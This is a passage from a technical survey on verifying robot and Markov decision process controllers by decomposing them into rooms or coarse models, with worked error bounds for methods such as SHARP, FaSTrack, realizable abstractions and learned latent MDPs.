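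This worked very well on a 250-by-250 grid of rooms with one-way doors, which has 660 million fine states but only 14 different kinds of room. A flat check ran out of its 16 GB of memory, while the check using the curves took 58 seconds with a tolerance of 0.01 for each part and 141 seconds with 0.0001. The final bounds were less than 10⁻²² apart. The rooms contain holes, so the chance of getting through hundreds of rooms is presumably almost zero, which makes the small gap less impressive.

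A grid in which each part was a dice game was a more realistic test of the error. With a tolerance of 0.01 for each part, the final error was 1, so the bounds were worthless. Reducing the tolerance to 0.0001 cut the final error to 0.0007 and raised the computing time from 46 to 88 seconds. A small tolerance for each part does not guarantee a useful result, so a verifier has to check the final error.

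### The cost of exits and loops

Each exit adds a dimension to the curve, and Watanabe and colleagues report difficulties with more than three exits. On a grid of rooms with two-way doors on all four sides, the method was still running after 15 minutes, while a flat check took 19 seconds, even though the grid had only 850,000 states. Each doorway cell through which the robot can leave counts as a separate exit, which is another reason to draw boundaries at narrow doorways.

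Two-way doors also allow loops, which can magnify small errors. Suppose that the robot reaches the goal from room B with a probability somewhere between 0.001 and 0.009, and goes back to room A with probability 0.99. From room A it always returns to B. The probability of eventually reaching the goal is then

p / (1 − 0.99),

which is 0.1 for p = 0.001 and 0.9 for p = 0.009. An error of 0.008 in one room has become an error of 0.8 in the result. The factor depends on how likely the loop is. For a robot that goes back one time in nine, it is only 1/(1 − 1/9), or about 1.13.

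Errors grow much more slowly if the system moves in one direction only. Watanabe and colleagues prove that when part A leads into part B, the error of the pair is at most A's error times its number of exits, plus B's error, plus any rounding error from joining them. In their example, A has two exits and an error of 0.1, and B has an error of 0.05. The pair's error can therefore be at most 0.25, and the actual bounds, 0.33 and 0.495, are 0.165 apart.

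### Working backwards from the goal

The verifier may never need much of a trade-off curve. If it already has the probability of completing the rest of the task from each exit, say 0.8 from one and 0.3 from the other, a single ordinary check finds the best policy. The algorithm in the caching paper by Watanabe and colleagues uses this by working backwards from the goal. It gives the goal the value 1, calculates values for the rooms that lead there, uses these as weights for the rooms before them, and so on. In a system with loops, it starts the values at 0 and repeats the calculation until they settle.

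The same kind of room may occur many times with slightly different weights. Suppose the algorithm has analysed the two-exit part for the weights (0.8, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.7), and the two policies above were the best. It now needs the result for (0.75, 0.3). The second policy achieves 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.51. The limits from the earlier analyses, together with the fact that the exit probabilities can't add up to more than 1, show that no policy achieves more than 0.516. If an error of 0.006 is acceptable, the algorithm can skip the analysis. (The experiments required errors below 0.00001, so it would have run a new one there.)

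This form of reuse was slow. Finding the upper limit requires solving a small optimisation problem in exact arithmetic, which can take as long as analysing the part again. On a looped chain of dice games with 4.9 million states, a version that reused only identical results took 13 seconds, while the version with approximate reuse took 47 seconds, including 26 spent reading the cache.

Working backwards did help with two-way doors. The version that reused only identical results solved the grid of 850,000 states in 32 seconds, while computing whole curves again timed out. The flat check took only 15 seconds. On the 660-million-state grid, a combination of backward values and trade-off curves took 273 seconds, most of it spent checking whether the result was precise enough to stop. Computing whole curves and the flat check both ran out of memory on this grid in the new comparison, although computing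 whole curves had succeeded on it in the earlier paper.

Watanabe and colleagues prove that if the algorithm stops, its answer is within the requested error, but they can't guarantee that it will stop. Parts that are harmless individually can form a loop when joined, and the robot can circulate in it forever. Such loops make it hard to prove that the upper bound will come down.

### Requirements of certainty

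Trade-off curves are unnecessary if the requirement is that something happens with probability 1. For instance, a patrolling robot might have to keep returning to a charger forever. Logicians call this an almost-sure Büchi objective. The verdict depends only on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are, so errors in the probabilities don't change it as long as the model assigns zero probability to exactly the moves that are impossible.

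van der Vegt, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs*, show what the verifier has to record about each part. For every policy that does not trap the robot without a charger, this is the set of exits the robot might take and whether it might visit a charger on the way. A part with four exits has at most 31 such combinations for each entry. With 20 exits, there could be about 2 million, because the number doubles with each exit.

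Their second algorithm avoids listing them all. It starts with a policy that keeps as many routes open as possible, then repeatedly removes those that lead to entries from which the robot cannot avoid failing, until no more need removing. Its running time is polynomial even in the number of exits.

However, certainty is a demanding requirement. In the example grid, the robot might slip into the stairwell from any neighbouring cell. If every route to the charger goes through such a cell, the robot can't be guaranteed to reach the charger without falling, whether the chance of a fall is one in nine or one in a billion.

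### Adjusting the resolution

The methods above take the division into parts as given. Another approach varies the size of the parts to suit the difficulty of each region. Hsu and colleagues do this for continuous systems, using the grids of several resolutions described earlier. In two dimensions, doubling both the cell width and the time interval leaves a quarter as many cells and half as many time steps, so covering the same area for the same length of time takes about an eighth of the updates. With six dimensions, the factor is 128. The computing time in their example only halved, presumably because the finer analysis near the obstacles still took time.

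Evangelidis, Vázquez and Gerasimou (2026), in *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement*, apply a similar idea to MDPs with a program called SHARP. It divides the states into blocks without merging them, so it still calculates a value for every state. It solves each block separately while holding the values just outside it fixed, and solves the block again when those values change enough. If the values inside a block differ by more than a set threshold, it splits the block further.

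Because the neighbouring values serve as weights for the exits, SHARP needs neither trade-off curves nor the assumption of a single useful exit. In return, it may have to solve the same block many times. How well this works depends on how strongly the blocks affect one another:

| Model | States | Standard method in PRISM | SHARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse with one wall, expected steps | 1.05 million | 118 s | 65 s |
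| 16 arenas in sequence, expected steps | 788,000 | 296 s | 153 s |
| Wireless network protocol, probability | 97,000 | 0.047 s | 5.28 s |

SHARP extends PRISM, an established probabilistic model checker. In the warehouse and the arenas, most moves stay within a block. But the stations in the wireless protocol share variables, so nearly every block depends on many others, and SHARP was more than 100 times slower than PRISM. SHARP also used 17 to 20 GB of memory on the million-state warehouses, compared with 5 to 7 GB for PRISM, so it doesn't help when memory is limited.

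Adaptive refinement contributed little to the speed. The fastest runs on the single-wall warehouse used 64 blocks and never split any of them. Refinement helped when Evangelidis and colleagues deliberately chose a bad division, with only nine blocks and walls running through them, and limited the computation for each block. The resulting policy was 21.6% away from the reference value without refinement and 0.04% away with three levels of it. Adaptive splitting seems most valuable as protection against poorly drawn blocks.

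SHARP's accuracy also depends on passing changes between blocks. If the threshold for solving a block again is too high, the program stops with outdated values. In one warehouse where the expected trip takes about 2,557 steps, every threshold up to 0.9976 gave an error of about 0.0001 steps. At 0.998, the error was nearly a million steps, and even the deepest refinement did not correct it.

For probabilities, Evangelidis and colleagues prove an error bound of

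(ε + η) / α,

where ε is the tolerance for solving each block, η is the largest remaining mismatch between blocks, and α is a minimum chance, at every step, that the run ends in success or failure. In the warehouse tests, ε was 0.000001, α was 0.0005 and the threshold allowed η to be as large as 0.001. These settings alone guarantee only an error below about 2, which is no use for a probability. The measured differences from PRISM were far smaller, at most 0.0000008 on one warehouse, but a comparison with PRISM is possible only where the flat model is small enough to solve.

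The bound is weakest for the safest systems. Far from the goal, a run can end on the next step only by failing, so α can't be larger than the chance of failure there. If a robot has a one-in-100,000 chance of failing at each step, ε and η together must be below 0.00000001 to guarantee an error of at most 0.001. A verifier who needs a proof would do better with a method that calculates lower and upper bounds directly, such as Junges and Spaan's.

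## When a guarantee on the coarse model holds for the fine-grained system

In the calculations so far, the coarse figures came from analysing or sampling each room in the fine model. Many coarse models are derived less strictly. For example, a planner may treat a robot as a point that moves in straight lines and turns instantly, because this makes planning fast, although no real robot moves like that. A guarantee about the point is useful only if some relation holds between the robot's motion and the point's, and what the verifier can conclude depends on that relation.

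### Which behaviours a coarse proof covers

A proof over the 20 crossing options holds only while the robot uses just those options. It no longer applies if an engineer adds an option for fetching the post, or if a fault makes the controller send arbitrary motor commands.

To cover every controller, the coarse model has to include everything the fine system can do. The verifier draws an arrow from one block to another whenever some action in some state of the first block might lead to the second. If no chain of arrows runs from the start to the stairwell, no controller can take the robot there. This guarantee is attractive when the controller is a large neural network that nobody can analyse, because the proof doesn't depend on the controller.

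The running example fails this test. Room 7 borders the stairwell, so there is an arrow from the room to the stairwell, and a bad enough controller could drive into it. The crossing options pass only because they steer away from the edge. The verifier can therefore prove a guarantee for a few controllers in the building as it is, but to get one for all controllers, the building's owner would have to put up a railing, which would remove the arrow.

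### Simulation relations

A simulation relation makes "includes everything the fine system can do" precise. It pairs fine states with coarse states so that:

1. Every fine starting state has a coarse starting state as a partner.
2. Partners have the same label, such as "safe" or "bad".
3. If s and c are partners and the fine system can move from s to s′, the coarse model can move from c to some partner of s′.

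For the robot, each cell's partner is its block. The coarse model needs an arrow from room 7 to itself, because most steps that start in the room also end there.

The first state of any run of the fine system has a coarse partner, and condition 3 supplies a partner for each later state in turn, so some coarse run follows the fine run step by step. By condition 2, the two runs have the same labels at every step, so if the fine run entered a bad state, the coarse run would too. Therefore, if no run of the coarse model enters a bad state, no run of the fine system does.

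The argument works for properties that must hold on every run, but not for claims that some run exists. The coarse model may contain a run from room 7 to room 8 even though the door is locked, because the definition allows extra coarse runs. A milder problem is that the arrow from room 7 to itself allows a coarse run that stays in room 7 forever. A check that the robot always reaches room 20 will therefore raise a false alarm unless the verifier also proves that the robot eventually leaves each room.

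When a controller chooses the actions and the environment determines their results, the relation has to treat actions and results differently. Under an *alternating* simulation relation, every action available in the coarse state has a counterpart in the related fine state, and every possible result of that counterpart is related to some result of the coarse action. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (2024) states that anyone with a controller for the coarse system can turn it into one for the fine system.

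A coarse action's counterpart may differ from one fine state to another. "Cross room 7" might mean "steer right" from the left-hand cells and "go straight" from the others, so the robot has to know which cell it is in. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) shows that this need for full state information is intrinsic to alternating simulation, and offers a stricter relation instead. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) gives a version in which each fine state belongs to one coarse state, and the same action must work from every fine state in that coarse state. The fine controller then only has to look up the current coarse state and apply the action chosen for it. A robot whose sensor identifies the room but not the cell could use such a controller, but it could not use the crossing options, because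 their policies choose a move for each cell.

### Approximate simulation

Exact matching rarely works for continuous motion, because a real robot is never precisely at the planned point. Pappas and Girard (2009), in *Hierarchical control system design using approximate simulation*, therefore allowed the two systems to differ by a bounded distance. Niu, Girard and Scarciotti (2026), in *Approximate Simulation-based Hierarchical Control of Nonlinear Systems*, restate the method and extend it. It needs an *interface*, a rule that turns each coarse command into a command for the real system, and a *simulation function* W, which gives a number for each pair of coarse and fine states. In the 2009 form, W has to satisfy two conditions:

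- W is at least the distance between the outputs of the two systems, such as the planned and actual positions.
- While the interface is in control, dW/dt < −W + g(v), where v is the size of the coarse command and g is an increasing function with g(0) = 0.

If g(v) = 0.6v and the plan never exceeds 0.5 metres per second, then g(v) is at most 0.3. W must fall whenever it reaches 0.3, so a robot that starts with W at or below 0.3 stays within 0.3 m of the plan forever. Halving the planned speed halves this distance, so a verifier can trade speed for accuracy without changing the robot.

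The method's second requirement is that the coarse model can produce every output the fine system can. If the robot only has to follow plans safely, the distance bound is enough by itself. But if no coarse plan reaches the target, the real robot might still be able to reach it unless the coarse model reproduces everything the robot can do.

The 2009 paper solved the problem only for linear systems. Niu and colleagues give a procedure for nonlinear systems, which involves solving partial differential equations, and apply it to an electronic voltage converter. *Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Linear Systems under Disturbances* (2020) points out that the standard framework ignores disturbances to the fine system, a gap that matters more for safety than the restriction to linear systems. With a gust of wind, the inequality above may be false, and the 0.3 m figure may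 no longer hold. The paper adds disturbances to the definition. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control for Continuous-time Systems via General Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations*, relax the relation further so that it allows larger mismatches between the two models.

### Tracking error and enlarged obstacles

A bound on the distance between the robot and its planned position guarantees safety if the planner keeps the plan farther than that distance from every obstacle. If the robot is always within 0.3 m of the planned point, the planner can enlarge every obstacle by 0.3 m and then plan as if the robot were a point. Any planned point outside the enlarged obstacles is more than 0.3 m from the real ones, so the robot can't be touching them.

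The drawback is most obvious at doors, where the walls grow inwards from both sides. A door 1 m wide leaves a gap of 0.4 m for a robot small enough to count as a point, or 0.1 m for a robot with a radius of 0.15 m. A door 0.6 m wide leaves no gap, so the planner will treat it as a wall. The robot might well fit through, but the verifier can't prove it without a tighter bound.

*FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calculates the worst-case distance between the real system and the planned point when disturbances such as wind act on the system. It treats tracking as a pursuit game in which the real system chases the planned point, the planned point moves to evade it within a speed limit, and the wind always blows in the least helpful direction. For each relative state r (the real system's state as seen from the planned point), a program computes V(r), the greatest distance that will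 ever separate them if both sides play optimally. The states where V is lowest form a set that the real system can always stay inside, and the size of that set is the tracking error bound.

The bound assumes the worst case, in which the planned path moves to evade the robot following it. Real planners don't produce such paths deliberately, but the assumption makes the bound hold for every plan within the speed limit, so it can be calculated once, before any plan is made. In flight, the computer only has to enlarge the obstacles, plan a path and look up the tracking command in a table.

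Herbert and colleagues applied the method to a simulated quadrotor drone with ten state variables. The drone tracked a planned point with three state variables, which moved at up to 0.5 metres per second in each direction, with wind of up to 0.1 metres per second. The bound on the distance between the drone and the point was 0.81 m in each direction. Each planning and control cycle took about 25 milliseconds on a desktop computer. The drone stayed within the bound and avoided obstacles that it could see only from 2 m away. However, with this bound the drone needs a door more than 1.62 m wide, which would keep it out of most buildings.

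The guarantee also allows the drone to use any controller while it is well inside the bound, such as one that saves fuel or an untested neural network. The drone has to switch to the pursuit game's optimal command only when it reaches the edge, and the proof holds provided that the switch works in time. Herbert and colleagues' system sends a command every 100 milliseconds, and they leave the movement between commands to other methods. A verifier would have to start the switch slightly before the edge, because the drone could otherwise cross it between commands.

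A finite bound exists only if the robot can catch up with the plan. Suppose the robot's top speed and the plan's speed are both 0.5 m/s, and a headwind slows the robot by 0.1 m/s. The robot then falls another 6 m behind every minute, so no fixed enlargement of the obstacles is enough. The longer version, *FaSTrack* (2021), adds two more vehicle models but leaves open how to tell in advance whether the calculation will settle on a finite bound. It also leaves sensing errors for future work, although obstacles must be at least 10 cm larger if the robot misjudges its position by 10 cm.

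### Learned tracking controllers

The table of V values covers a grid over the relative states, which becomes too large as the number of state variables increases. Herbert and colleagues managed ten only by splitting the drone's motion into three separate problems, one for each direction in space. Li, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking*, replace the grid with neural networks. They train one network to track the plan and another to represent a function V of the tracking error e, together with an ellipsoid that limits the error. A solver then looks for violations of two conditions:

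- Wherever V(e) is at least 1, V is falling, whatever the planner and the permitted disturbances do.
- Wherever V(e) is at most 1, e lies inside the ellipsoid.

An error that starts with V at most 1 always stays inside the ellipsoid, because V does not rise at the level V = 1. The planner therefore enlarges the obstacles by the ellipsoid. Li and colleagues add violations of this condition to the training data, as in Žikelić and colleagues' method. Li and colleagues also train the controller to imitate an expert that optimises each command over the next few moments, which gives the controller a reasonable start.

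They tried the method on a car, a more detailed car model and the same ten-variable drone. In the simulated runs, the tracking errors stayed within their bounds. For the detailed car, feeding violations back into training greatly reduced the share of fresh random samples that broke the conditions. But verification requires a solver run that finds no violation, and the algorithm doesn't always end with one. If it reaches its limit on training rounds, it returns its latest controller anyway. Even a run that finds no violation covers only the region the solver searched, to within its numerical precision, so that region has to contain every error with V at most 1.

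Two other recent methods connect the coarse model to the full system differently. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* addresses neural planners whose paths a vehicle often can't follow exactly. A small tracking network corrects the errors, and the verification computes the reachable states around one particular plan. This avoids assuming the worst possible plan, but every new plan needs its own check. *Safety-Critical Control via Recurrent Tracking Functions* (2025) extends a safety guarantee from a reduced model to the full one. One sufficient condition is that the velocity error decays exponentially, which the engineer still has to prove for the real controller.

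### Realizable abstractions

For probabilistic models, Cipollone and colleagues call a coarse model *realizable* if options in the fine model can deliver roughly what it promises. For each coarse action, the model promises a discounted reward R̄ inside the block and, for every other block r, a discounted probability P̄(r) of going there next. An option started in entry state s actually delivers R(s) and P(s, r). The action is (α, β)-realizable if some option satisfies, for every entry state s,

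(1 − γ) · (R̄ − R(s)) ≤ α

(1 − γ) · (P̄(r) − P(s, r)) ≤ β for every other block r.

α limits the missing reward, and β limits the missing probability of each exit. The factor 1 − γ puts both on a scale from 0 to 1, but the shortfall in probability that β allows is larger than β itself. With γ = 0.99, β = 0.001 allows each discounted exit probability to fall short by 0.1.

Theorem 1 then limits how far a plan's value in the fine model can fall below its value in the coarse one. With n coarse states and a coarse discount factor γ̄,

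coarse value − fine value ≤ α / (1 − γ)² + β · n / ((1 − γ)² · (1 − γ̄)).

The proof goes through the plan one option at a time. Each option can lose up to α/(1 − γ) in reward, once the scaling is undone. It can also miss the exit that the coarse model predicted, and then the run loses whatever it would have earned from there. The proof adds up these losses over all the options, discounting each option's loss by at least one more factor of γ than the previous one's, so the discounts sum to at most 1/(1 − γ).

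Take α = 0, β = 0.001, 20 coarse states, γ = 0.99 and γ̄ = 0.9:

| Factor | Value | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.001 | Scaled shortfall at each exit |
| n | 20 | Any block might be the next one |
| 1/(1 − γ) | 100 | Undoes the scaling of β |
| 1/(1 − γ) | 100 | Adds up the losses of all later options |
| 1/(1 − γ̄) | 10 | The most a run could have earned after the missed exit |

The product is 2,000. Rewards are at most 1 per action, so no coarse value can exceed 10 and no fine value can exceed 100. A bound of 2,000 therefore provides no information. Reducing the bound to 1 requires β to be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, but a bound of 1 is still useless for a reach-avoid property, whose value never exceeds 1. Reducing it to 0.01 requires β to be at most 5 × 10⁻⁹.

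The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every model with these discounts and this number of blocks. A verifier who knows more about the model can use tighter figures in the same proof. In a row of rooms, only two blocks can come next besides the stairwell, which has value zero, so 2 can replace 20. A reach-avoid run can earn at most 1 after any exit, so 1 can replace 10. If every option lasts at least 40 steps, each option's loss counts for at most 0.99⁴⁰, or 0.67, as much as the previous one's, and the losses add up to a factor of about 3 instead of 100. These figures reduce the bound to about 0.6, which is still large because β = 0.001 allows each exit probability to be wrong by 0.1. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, β must be at most about 0.000017, which is over 3,000 times the limit from the theorem's general form.

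The conditions also limit how much less likely an exit can be than in the coarse model, but not how much more likely other outcomes can be. Suppose that in the coarse model the robot crosses room 7 with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays there, while in the fine-grained system it crosses with probability 0.9 and otherwise falls down the stairs. The exit is as likely as in the coarse model, so the action is realizable with β = 0. The difference is harmless for reaching the target, because staying and falling are both failures. But a claim based on the coarse model that the robot never enters the stairwell would be false, and the theorem would not contradict it.

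### Discounted values and safety probabilities

Discounting penalises slow crossings as well as failures, so even a tight bound on a discounted value would not be a bound on the chance of staying safe. With γ = 0.99, an option that crosses in 50 steps and fails one time in ten has a value of 0.9 × 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.54. An option that takes 70 steps and never fails has a value of 0.99⁷⁰, or 0.49, so a planner that maximises the discounted value will choose the faster, more dangerous option.

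Setting γ to 1 would solve this, but Theorem 1 would then involve division by zero. Moving γ closer to 1 reduces the problem but makes the theorem's factor of 1/(1 − γ)² very large. At γ = 0.99999, a success that is certain to occur after 1,000 steps keeps 99% of its value, but the factor is 10 billion.

Many methods for training safe policies limit the expected total number of unsafe steps. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, show when such a limit is enough to make a whole run safe with high probability. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, so if that number is at most 0.01 over the whole run, undiscounted, the robot stays safe throughout with probability at least 0.99. However, a high probability of staying safe doesn't guarantee a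 low expected count. A robot that gets stuck in a forbidden zone for 500 steps on one trip in 1,000 has an expected count of 0.5 per trip, even if its other trips are entirely safe.

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that a cumulative constraint is more lenient than a requirement on the whole run when its limit is larger, as designers often choose. Discounting makes the constraint even more lenient. With γ = 0.99, a fall at step 460 counts as less than 0.01, so a robot that is certain to fall at that step would satisfy a discounted limit of 0.01.

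*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repairs the discounted version by changing the cost. To allow a failure probability of δ over T steps, it assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most 0. Without discounting, this guarantees a failure probability of at most δ. With discounting, the failure probability can exceed δ by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ. The designer can eliminate this error by replacing δ/(T + 1) with a smaller number, δγᵀ(1 − γ)/(1 − γᵀ⁺¹). For T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, that number is more than 2,000 times smaller, which makes the constraint so strict that many good policies would fail it.

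### What stops errors from adding up

If nothing corrects them, small mismatches accumulate with the number of steps. *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (2016) allows two kinds of error at each step. The two models' outputs may differ by up to ε, and with probability δ they may differ by any amount. The verifier handles ε by enlarging the bad set, as in the tracking method. But δ enters through the factor (1 − δ)ᴺ⁺¹, where N is the horizon, so this risk accumulates with each step. If δ = 0.0001 applied to each of 20 room crossings instead of each of 1,000 steps, the loss would fall from nearly 10% to 0.2%.

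Errors in position behave better if the controller keeps correcting them. Suppose every step adds 3 cm of error. What happens next depends on how the error carries over from one step to the next:

| Existing error at each step | Total after 50 steps | Total after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 10% | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Stays the same | 1.5 m | 30 m |
| Grows by 5% | 6.3 m | Over 10²⁰ m |

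Engineers call the dynamics in the top row *contracting*. The error settles at 0.3 m, where the 10% correction equals the 3 cm added, and stays there. Without correction, the model becomes useless well before the robot crosses the building. Motion near a pillar is a common example of error growth, because two robots a centimetre apart may pass on opposite sides. Following a fixed plan avoids this because the plan specifies which side to take.

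Rabiei and colleagues carry the idea over to probabilities. They train a drone's policy on a reduced model in which the drone tilts instantly to any angle the policy asks for. In the full model, a separate controller turns the drone towards that angle, and the tilt lags behind. If the policy is safe in the reduced model with probability 1 − δ, the full system is safe with probability at least

1 − δ − L · (e₀ + bD) / (1 − a).

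Here e₀ is the initial error in tilt, a is the fraction of the error that remains after each step, b is the error added per unit of change in the requested angle, and D is the total expected change over the run. L limits how much an error in tilt can change the probabilities of the next move. Dividing by 1 − a adds up the fading effects of each change, so a single change contributes a fixed amount however long the flight lasts.

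New changes still add to the total. With e₀ = 0, L = 0.1, a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the guarantee loses 0.02 × D. The loss is 0.01 for a flight through one room with D = 0.5, but 0.2 for a flight through 20 such rooms. Contraction therefore keeps the total small only if the policy makes few large changes. Rabiei and colleagues leave guaranteeing this to future work.

In their experiment, the drone had to reach a target on the edge of the forbidden area, so any overshoot was a violation. They varied the stiffness and damping of the tilt controller and tried 100 starting states for each setting. Violations occurred only with slow, weakly damped controllers, which also had the largest tilt errors. For the other settings, 100 runs without a violation are too few to rule out a failure rate of 2%.

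Where the dynamics don't contract on their own, the robot can remove the error by ending each option in a known set, such as a doorway, that the next option's guarantee fully covers. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) builds this into the controller. The method computes a set for each time step, working backwards from the end, then trains a neural network to drive every state in one set towards the centre of the next, which leaves some margin for error on all sides.

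Re-entry stops distances from accumulating, but the chances of missing a doorway still add up from room to room.

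## Finite coarse models learned from data

Most of the methods so far start from a hand-written fine model. For a warehouse robot that shares its aisles with forklifts and workers, engineers can draw a map of the rooms, but they can't list the probabilities of everything that might happen inside one. At best they have a simulator, which produces one random next state at a time without giving its probability. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) learn a finite coarse model of each room from such a simulator and then plan over the map.

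### Learning a model of each room

For each exit of each room, the method trains a policy to leave through that exit without entering a bad state. It also trains an encoder φ, a neural network that assigns each fine state to one of a finite number of latent states, and another network that gives the probability of each next latent state. Together these define a latent MDP. The policy's only input is the latent state, so it behaves the same way in all fine states that share one. A program can then calculate exactly how well the policy does in the latent MDP, which would be impossible in the room itself. The latent MDPs in the experiments had 8,192 or 16,384 states.

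Earlier methods trained a policy first and then distilled it by fitting a smaller model and a simpler policy to its behaviour. Delgrange and colleagues train the policy and the latent MDP together. Their algorithm, WAE-DQN, alternates between improving the latent MDP and improving the policy. It updates the encoder and the latent probabilities so that the latent MDP predicts recorded steps better. It updates the policy by deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action and then favours the action with the highest estimate.

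### Planning over the map

Whenever the robot enters a room, a planner chooses an exit, and the policy for that exit takes over. The choice has to depend on which entrance the robot used. In the paper's example, a room has two entrances. From the first, the policy for the right-hand exit reaches a bad state, so the planner has to choose the upper exit. From the second, the right-hand exit is the correct choice. A planner that based its choice only on the current room would choose the same exit from both entrances and fail from one of them.

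Delgrange and colleagues prove that remembering the previous room is enough. The planning problem then reduces to a small MDP with one state for each way of going from a room to its neighbour, plus a failure state. Its size depends only on the map, not on room size. Choosing an exit leads to the next room with a probability equal to the policy's average discounted value, and to the failure state otherwise. If two successive crossings take three steps each, each has value γ³, and their product γ⁶ is the correct value for six steps. The usual drawback of discounting remains, since with γ = 0.99 the model gives each of these perfectly safe crossings about a 3% chance of failure.

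This reduction is exact if the door alone determines the probabilities of the entry states. That condition failed in the earlier example of rooms 7 and 8, and moving obstacles make it harder to meet. A forklift that was close behind the robot at one door will probably be close behind it at the next.

### The transition loss

All of these calculations use the latent MDP, so the verifier needs to know how far its values are from the real ones. Delgrange and colleagues measure this with the transition loss, which compares two ways of getting from a fine state to a next latent state. One takes a real step and encodes the result. The other encodes the present state and takes a step in the latent MDP. If P is the real transition function and P̄ the latent one, the loss is

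L = average of D( φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a) ),

where φP is the distribution of the encoded next state and the average covers the states s and actions a that occur in the long run under the policy. D is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the robot really goes to latent state A with probability 0.7 and to B with 0.3, while the latent MDP gives 0.6 and 0.4, D is 0.1.

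If the loss were zero, visited states that share a latent state would have the same probabilities of moving to each latent state. If the labels were also correct, this would be bisimulation restricted to what the policy does. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces bisimulation back to lumpability, a condition from 1960 under which a Markov chain remains Markov after some of its states are merged.

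The first bound concerns the average gap between real and latent values over all visited states. It is at most

γL / (1 − γ).

A verifier cares more about the gap at the start of a run, which could be much larger than the average. If an episode (one run up to a reset) lasts 100 steps, the reset state accounts for only one visited state in 100, so its gap could be 100 times the average without contradicting the first bound. Theorem 1 therefore multiplies by the average episode length H:

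gap at the start ≤ L · H / (1 − γ).

With L = 0.01, H = 100 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.01 × 100 × 100 = 100, which is uninformative because the value lies between 0 and 1. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.01, the loss must be at most 0.000001, meaning that the latent probabilities are wrong by at most one part in a million on average.

A more direct argument gives a better bound, without any discounting, if running out of time counts as a failure. One can run the real environment and the latent MDP side by side from the same start, pairing their random outcomes so that at each step they separate with probability equal to D at that step. The expected total of D over an episode is L · H, so the chance that they separate before the end is at most L · H. Until they separate, they have the same labels, and they succeed or fail together. The two success probabilities therefore differ by at most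 L · H.

| Quantity | Bound | For a loss of 0.01 | Loss needed for a bound of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap in discounted value | γL / (1 − γ) | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| Gap in discounted value at the start | L · H / (1 − γ) | 100 | 0.000001 |
| Gap in undiscounted success probability | L · H | 1 | 0.0001 |

(All figures use γ = 0.99 and H = 100.)

The last bound can't be improved much in general. Suppose the latent MDP is right everywhere except at one spot beside the stairwell, which the robot reaches on one trip in 100. The robot always falls there, but the latent MDP predicts that it never does. The spot accounts for one step in 10,000, so the loss is only 0.0001, yet the latent MDP misses falls on 1% of trips.

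### Estimating the loss

Nobody can compute the loss directly because the real transition probabilities are unknown, so Delgrange and colleagues run the policy in the simulator. After each step, they look up the probability that the latent MDP assigned to the latent state that came next. They average these probabilities and subtract the result from 1.

This never underestimates the loss on average, so it is safe for an upper bound, but it counts genuine randomness as error. A latent MDP that correctly gives a fair coin a probability of 0.5 for each side scores 0.5 instead of 0. For the robot on the grid, with its usual slip probabilities, a flawless model with one latent state per cell scores

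1 − (2/3)² − 3 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.52.

More training or more data can't reduce that figure. If the simulator can return to the same fine state many times, a verifier could estimate the real distribution there and compare it directly with the latent one. This would remove the problem but take many more steps.

By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 sampled steps are enough to bound the loss with a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence. But the first bound multiplies the loss by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99, so a margin of 0.01 on the average gap requires 99² times as many samples, or about 147 million. Those samples estimate only an upper bound on the gap, and the gap itself may be far smaller. For the gap at the start of a run, with 100-step episodes and an estimated loss of 0.000001, the paper's formula requires nearly 2 trillion steps. Hoeffding's inequality also assumes independent samples, and consecutive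 steps of one run aren't independent, so the number of steps actually needed is higher.

Testing the finished controller requires much less data. About 15,000 complete episodes, or 1.5 million steps, are enough to bound its undiscounted success probability with a margin of 0.01. The latent MDPs are worth learning only if the verifier wants predictions for many plans or maps without running each one.

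### From single rooms to the whole map

Each policy trains in its own room, starting from entry positions the simulator picks at random. During deployment, the robot enters each room wherever the previous policy leaves it, so it may spend more time in states that were rare during training. A latent MDP with a small average training loss could still model those states poorly.

Theorem 5 handles this by adding an entrance loss, which compares the real distribution of entry states with a learned latent one. It also multiplies the average loss of the rooms by a constant K to allow for the change in how often the robot visits each state. The theorem requires that training covers every state the robot will keep visiting in use. Under these conditions, the gap for the whole task shrinks to zero as the losses do.

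However, the constant K can be very large. When training and use involve the same entry states, the paper's formula for K includes the largest ratio between an entry state's frequencies in use and in training, raised to the power of the number of states in the room. If one entry state is 1% more common in use than in training and the room has 1,000 states, this factor is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. The real effect is probably much smaller, but a verifier would have to prove that another way. The theorem shows that training rooms separately can work in principle, but it gives no usable figure for a particular building.

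### The case studies

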